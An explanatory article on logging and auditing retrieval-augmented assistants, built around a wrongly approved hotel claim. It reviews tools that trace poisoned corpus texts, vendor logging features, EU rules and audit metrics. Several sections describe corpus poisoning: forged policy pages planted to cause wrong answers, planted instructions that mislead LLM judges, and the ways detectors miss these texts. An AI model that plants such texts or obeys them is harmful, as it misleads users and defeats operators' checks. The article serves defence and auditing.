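| Search query | "hotel limit Lisbon" | Did the assistant search for the right thing? |
| Corpus version | Index built on 11 May, with its root hash | What could the search have found? |
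| Chunks returned, by rank | 1. Travel policy, version 6; 2. Meal allowances; 3. Travel policy, version 7 | Did the search find the current limit? |
| Text shown to the model | The first two chunks, in full | Did the model see the current limit? |
| Memory read | One note, about the employee's preferred airline | Could an old note have supplied the figure? |
| Model, settings and instructions | Model version and prompt template 12 | Can an auditor repeat the run? |
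| Answer and citations | "200 euros is within the limit", citing the travel policy | What did the employee see? |
| Action | Claim approved and sent for payment | What does the company have to undo? |

The search found version 7, which contains the 150-euro limit, but ranked it third. The prompt had room for only two chunks, so the model never received the new limit. The fault was in the index, which still contained version 6 six weeks after it had expired, and a better model would have made the same mistake. An auditor with only the list of search results would probably conclude that the model had failed to use the new limit.

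If neither chunk had mentioned 200 euros, the auditor would have looked at the memory next, and then at the model's parameters. If several texts had contained the figure, a removal test could have shown which ones influenced the answer.

The log should also list any documents that a filter removed, with the reason. If someone had entered the wrong start date for version 7, a validity filter would have dropped it from the results. For an agent that searches several times, each entry also needs the number of the step that led to it.

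The program that runs the model should write these entries, because the model's own account of its sources can be wrong. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues treat how a record was produced as worth recording too. In the table, for example, software recorded the list of chunks directly, but the model wrote the citation.

### Finding every planted text

If the assistant had instead approved 400 euros because of the forged policy page, deleting that page might not be enough. An attacker may have planted several versions, and the next one would move up in the results. Two tools from a team led by researchers at Nankai University in China search for all the planted versions, starting from a question and the wrong answer a user reported.

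*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first tool, RAGForensics. It retrieves the five texts that best match the question, and a language model flags any that seem designed to produce the reported answer, true or false. RAGForensics sets the flagged texts aside and searches again without them, repeating this until it has found five texts that aren't flagged.

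RAGForensics was tested on three sets of questions with three kinds of attack, using 50 wrong answers for each combination and five planted texts per question. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones. When the planted texts contained the correct answer as a disguise, it missed at most 4.7% of them.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents the second tool, RAGOrigin, which works in three steps. First, it determines how many texts to examine. It ranks the corpus by similarity to the question and gives the model the first five texts, then the next five, and so on. It stops when half of the groups tried so far don't produce the wrong answer. For example, if the first two groups lead to the wrong answer of 400 euros and the next two don't, RAGOrigin examines 20 texts.

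Next, it gives each text u a responsibility score:

RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

ES is the similarity between the embeddings of the text and the question. SC measures how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the text, and GC measures how well it can predict the reported answer after reading the text and the question. RAGOrigin puts the three scores on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then averages them.

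The genuine policy page matches the question about as well as the forged one, so the difference between them has to come from GC. In an invented example, the forged page scores 0.8, 0.7 and, for GC, 1.5, which average 1.0. The genuine page has the same first two scores, but its GC is −1.2 because it makes "400" unlikely, so its average is 0.1.

Finally, a standard clustering method divides the texts into high-scoring and low-scoring groups, and RAGOrigin flags the high-scoring group. Nobody has to choose a threshold, but the method always produces two groups, so it flags some texts even when none is to blame.

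In the main tests, with nine attacks on five corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, RAGOrigin missed less than 1% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless ones. After the researchers deleted the flagged texts, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics chips and cost less than a tenth of a cent in model fees.

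Four of the attacks in the same tests make the system refuse to answer. On two of the corpora, RAGForensics missed 54 to 87% of the texts planted for these attacks. The researchers think that instructions in the texts misled the model judging them. A tool that uses a language model to read suspicious text can be manipulated in the same way as the assistant.

ContextCite, which estimates influence from random removals, also did poorly. It missed 24 to 36% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged 24 to 36% of the harmless ones. The researchers attribute this to its reliance on a single measure, but repeating each false claim in five texts may also have lowered its scores.

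RAGOrigin missed up to 80% of the planted texts when it examined only the five texts the model had read. In the worst case, nearly all five were planted, and the clustering step apparently split them into two groups and classed most of them as harmless. Planted texts ranked just below the top five would also be missed and could cause the same wrong answer later. The log therefore needs to record the corpus version as well as the search results. RAGOrigin still worked when the researchers added ten relevant texts per question after the wrong answer, but if someone has since deleted or rewritten the planted page, only an old copy of the corpus will contain it.

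Tracing a bad answer to the right document may not be precise enough. According to *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), the harmful part can be a short phrase within a much longer passage, and scoring the whole passage mixes it with harmless text. The paper therefore proposes tracing poisoned text down to the character. If someone has altered one sentence in a long wiki article, the operator could then restore that sentence and keep the rest.

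### When nobody reports the answer

Both Nankai tools depend on a user noticing the mistake and reporting it honestly. An employee whose 200-euro room has been approved has little reason to complain. For spending limits, the finance department would do better to compare every approved amount with the current policy automatically and trace any mismatch to its source.

A false report can do harm too. If someone reports the correct limit of 150 euros as an error, either tool will look for texts that lead to 150 and may flag the genuine policy page. *Who Taught the Lie?* acknowledges this risk and recommends that a person check the result. The operator should also quarantine flagged pages instead of deleting them, so it can restore a genuine page and keep a forged one as evidence.

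A wrong answer can come from the model itself rather than from a document. RAGOrigin tests for this by asking the model the same question without any documents. If the model gives the same wrong answer, RAGOrigin attributes the error to the model. This check recognised 97% of the errors that occurred without an attack. But 200 euros is a plausible guess for a hotel limit, so the model might give it without documents even though version 6 caused the actual approval. The check would then attribute the error to the model instead of the page.

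Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, describe TRACE, which needs no report because it runs before the model answers. For each retrieved document, it calculates how much a small change to each token would affect the probability that the model continues with "Yes, the answer is:". In symbols, with y for that phrase and xᵢ for the embedding of token i:

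Influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖, with the gradient taken with respect to xᵢ

TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each document, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. It keeps those that recur across several documents, such as "400". It then repeats the calculation with each remaining word or phrase in place of "Yes, the answer is:", and raises an alarm if influential tokens again recur. Computing the gradients requires access to the model's parameters, which most companies that rent a model don't have. The Nankai tools can work with rented models.

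The tests covered six small models and one kind of attack, with five planted texts per question and five retrieved. This table compares the results with those of the other two tools:

| Method | Needs a reported answer? | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics, original tests | Yes | 97–100% of planted texts | 0.4–2.7% of harmless texts |
| RAGForensics, retest with attacks that cause refusals | Yes | 13–46% of planted texts | 0–4% of harmless texts |
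| RAGOrigin | Yes | Over 99% of planted texts | Up to 3% of harmless texts |
| TRACE, balanced setting | No | 88% of attacked questions | 13% of ordinary questions |

The false-alarm rates measure different things because RAGForensics and RAGOrigin examine texts after a known failure, while TRACE would run on every question. Suppose an assistant answers 100,000 questions and attackers have targeted 100 of them. TRACE would catch about 88 of the 100 but also raise about 13,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 150 would be real. Chen and colleagues warn about this and recommend TRACE only as a first screening step.

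TRACE also raises false alarms when genuine documents agree. In a small test of 17 questions, each with at least three genuine passages supporting the right answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. A company could see many such alarms if its handbook, intranet and travel guide all correctly give the same limit.

None of the three methods distinguishes a deliberately false document from an outdated one. RAGForensics would probably flag version 6 of the travel policy because it leads to the answer of 200 euros. That would help the auditor find the document, but the auditor would still need a record of its origin to tell whether it was forged. The two Nankai papers also exclude attacks that aim to cause random errors, because a random wrong answer gives too little information to trace.

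### What vendors record

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed what Amazon's Bedrock service, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer for monitoring models in use. All four have features that link an answer to retrieved sources. For example, Bedrock returns source addresses with the retrieved text, and Anthropic can attach citations to the answer. None of the four offers cryptographic proof of where the documents in a corpus came from. Anthropic and Google sign parts of a model's reasoning so they can detect later changes, but they don't sign the documents the model reads.

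Ansari rates retrieval logging as "currently deployable", which means only that a large provider has the basic technology in commercial use. He also rates it against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles such as user or operator. He judges it adequate against none of them, partly adequate against four, inadequate against two and not applicable to six. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the paper's 20 mechanisms and agreed on five.

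The review uses vendor documentation from 22 May 2026, so features may have changed. Most of the features it lists return links or citations with the answer, but the operator's software has to save them. Vendors' logs may not last long enough to help. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, so an entry from 12 May would be gone by 20 June. Google keeps its own for 90 days, or 60 for certain models. Some of Google's data-access logs exist only if the customer has turned them on.

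Palo Alto Networks' *Manage knowledge sources (preview)* describes a feature for security teams that logs when someone uploads, deletes, enables or disables a source. It also shows each source's author and creation date, and when an agent uses a source, the log includes the source's name. But a name such as "Travel policy" may not show whether the agent read version 6 or version 7. A linked source can update automatically every 24 hours, so its text may change while its name stays the same.

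### Duties and advice

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and it requires both providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep the logs for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that it postpones the part of the Act (chapter III, sections 1 to 3) that contains them. The Slovenian regulator gives the new dates in AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*:

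| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment or education | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by EU product-safety and similar sectoral laws | 2 August 2028 |

An assistant that only files hotel claims is probably not high-risk, but one that screens job applicants normally would be. The logging duty is also general and does not list retrieved chunks, ranks or corpus versions, so an operator could keep logs for six months and still be unable to explain the 200 euros.

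The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A handbook that the assistant only searches is not training content, so an auditor can't expect to find a company's retrieval corpus in that summary.

Data-protection law already applies to any personal data in the corpus. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their data corrected or erased. In the DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), Germany's data-protection authorities see an advantage in retrieval because operators can update, delete and disclose stored documents more easily than knowledge in a model's parameters. They add that retrieval does not make an unlawfully trained model lawful, and that operators must regularly check whether their documents are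 current and complete.

"Easily" is optimistic, because deleted embeddings can remain in a database's files. The Bavarian authority BayLfD pays more attention to this risk and says operators need to, among other steps, protect the vector database against unauthorised access and reconstruction.

The German DSK recommends removing headers, footers and page numbers before splitting a document into chunks, because they interfere with the search. This could make tracing harder, since the header may contain the document's version and expiry date. Software should copy both into each chunk's record before removing the header.

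Guidance from security and standards bodies is voluntary. In its 2025 list of the main risks for language-model applications, the security non-profit OWASP recommends keeping detailed, unalterable logs of retrieval. The 2024 generative AI profile from NIST, the US standards agency, suggests checking sources and citations before release and during use.

### The cost of keeping logs

A full log can be large because an agent's prompt grows with every search. Suppose an agent retrieves ten chunks of 1,000 characters in each of five searches, and each prompt repeats everything found so far. The five prompts contain 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 chunks, or 150 in total. At 10,000 tasks a day, saving every prompt in full takes about 1.5 gigabytes a day, or 550 gigabytes a year. Saving each chunk once per task takes a third of that. Saving only a 100-byte reference with a hash for each chunk takes about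 18 gigabytes a year, but then the operator must keep every old version of the documents to be able to recover the text.

Privacy is the harder problem. The log of one claim can reveal a medical appointment, and the logs of a personnel assistant may contain excerpts from the salary list. Anyone who can read all the logs can therefore get around the access rights on the original files. Logging references instead of copied text helps here as well, because the text stays in one place under its usual access rights and an erasure request requires fewer deletions. The operator can then keep the text for a few months and the list of document versions for longer.

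The people under investigation may also be able to edit the log. An administrator who forgot to remove version 6 could delete the entry that shows it. Linking the entries by hashes and regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside the team makes later changes detectable, but doesn't help if the software wrote a false entry. Such protection seems rare. Wang and colleagues found few reports of tamper-evident logs among the 71 works they reviewed, and they list auditing that protects privacy as an open problem.

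### What to measure between incidents

Logs can also reveal a problem before anyone approves a wrong claim. An auditor could track these measures every week:

| Measure | How to calculate it | When to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Expired text | Share of chunks shown to the model after their expiry date | Any value above zero |
| Age | Time since the responsible department last confirmed each retrieved document | When it exceeds the department's review period |
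| Known origin | Share of chunks shown to the model that have a verified source and a matching hash | When the share falls |
| Withdrawal time | Hours from withdrawing a document until no search, saved answer or note returns its content | When it exceeds the operator's limit |
| New sources | Websites, accounts and upload channels that supplied a chunk for the first time | When the number rises suddenly |

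The expiry check would have flagged version 6 in the first week of April. A document's age is harder to interpret, since a ten-year-old rule may still be in force and a page published yesterday may be forged. The date a document was last confirmed is therefore more useful than its publication date.

The auditor should calculate the share of text with known origin from the chunks the model reads, not from the whole corpus. For example, 98% of the documents might have a verified source, while the other 2% are popular forum threads that supply 30% of the chunks in the prompts. The share with known origin would then be 70%. The definition of "verified" also has to stay fixed, or the team could raise the figure by labelling every file "internal upload".

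To measure withdrawal time, the operator can add a harmless test page with an invented fact, such as the opening hours of a room that doesn't exist. After having the assistant use the page, the operator withdraws it and asks about the room every hour. The slowest result matters more than the average, because one forgotten copy can cause another wrong approval.

A jump in new sources can have a harmless cause, such as a newly loaded dataset. But if 90 new accounts appear in a week that normally brings 12, and most of them write about the same hotel, someone should read their posts before the assistant can retrieve them.

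Finally, the auditor can test the log by choosing 20 approvals at random each month and trying to explain each one from the log alone. If all 20 attempts succeed, the auditor can be 95% confident that the log is inadequate for fewer than 14% of approvals, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.049.
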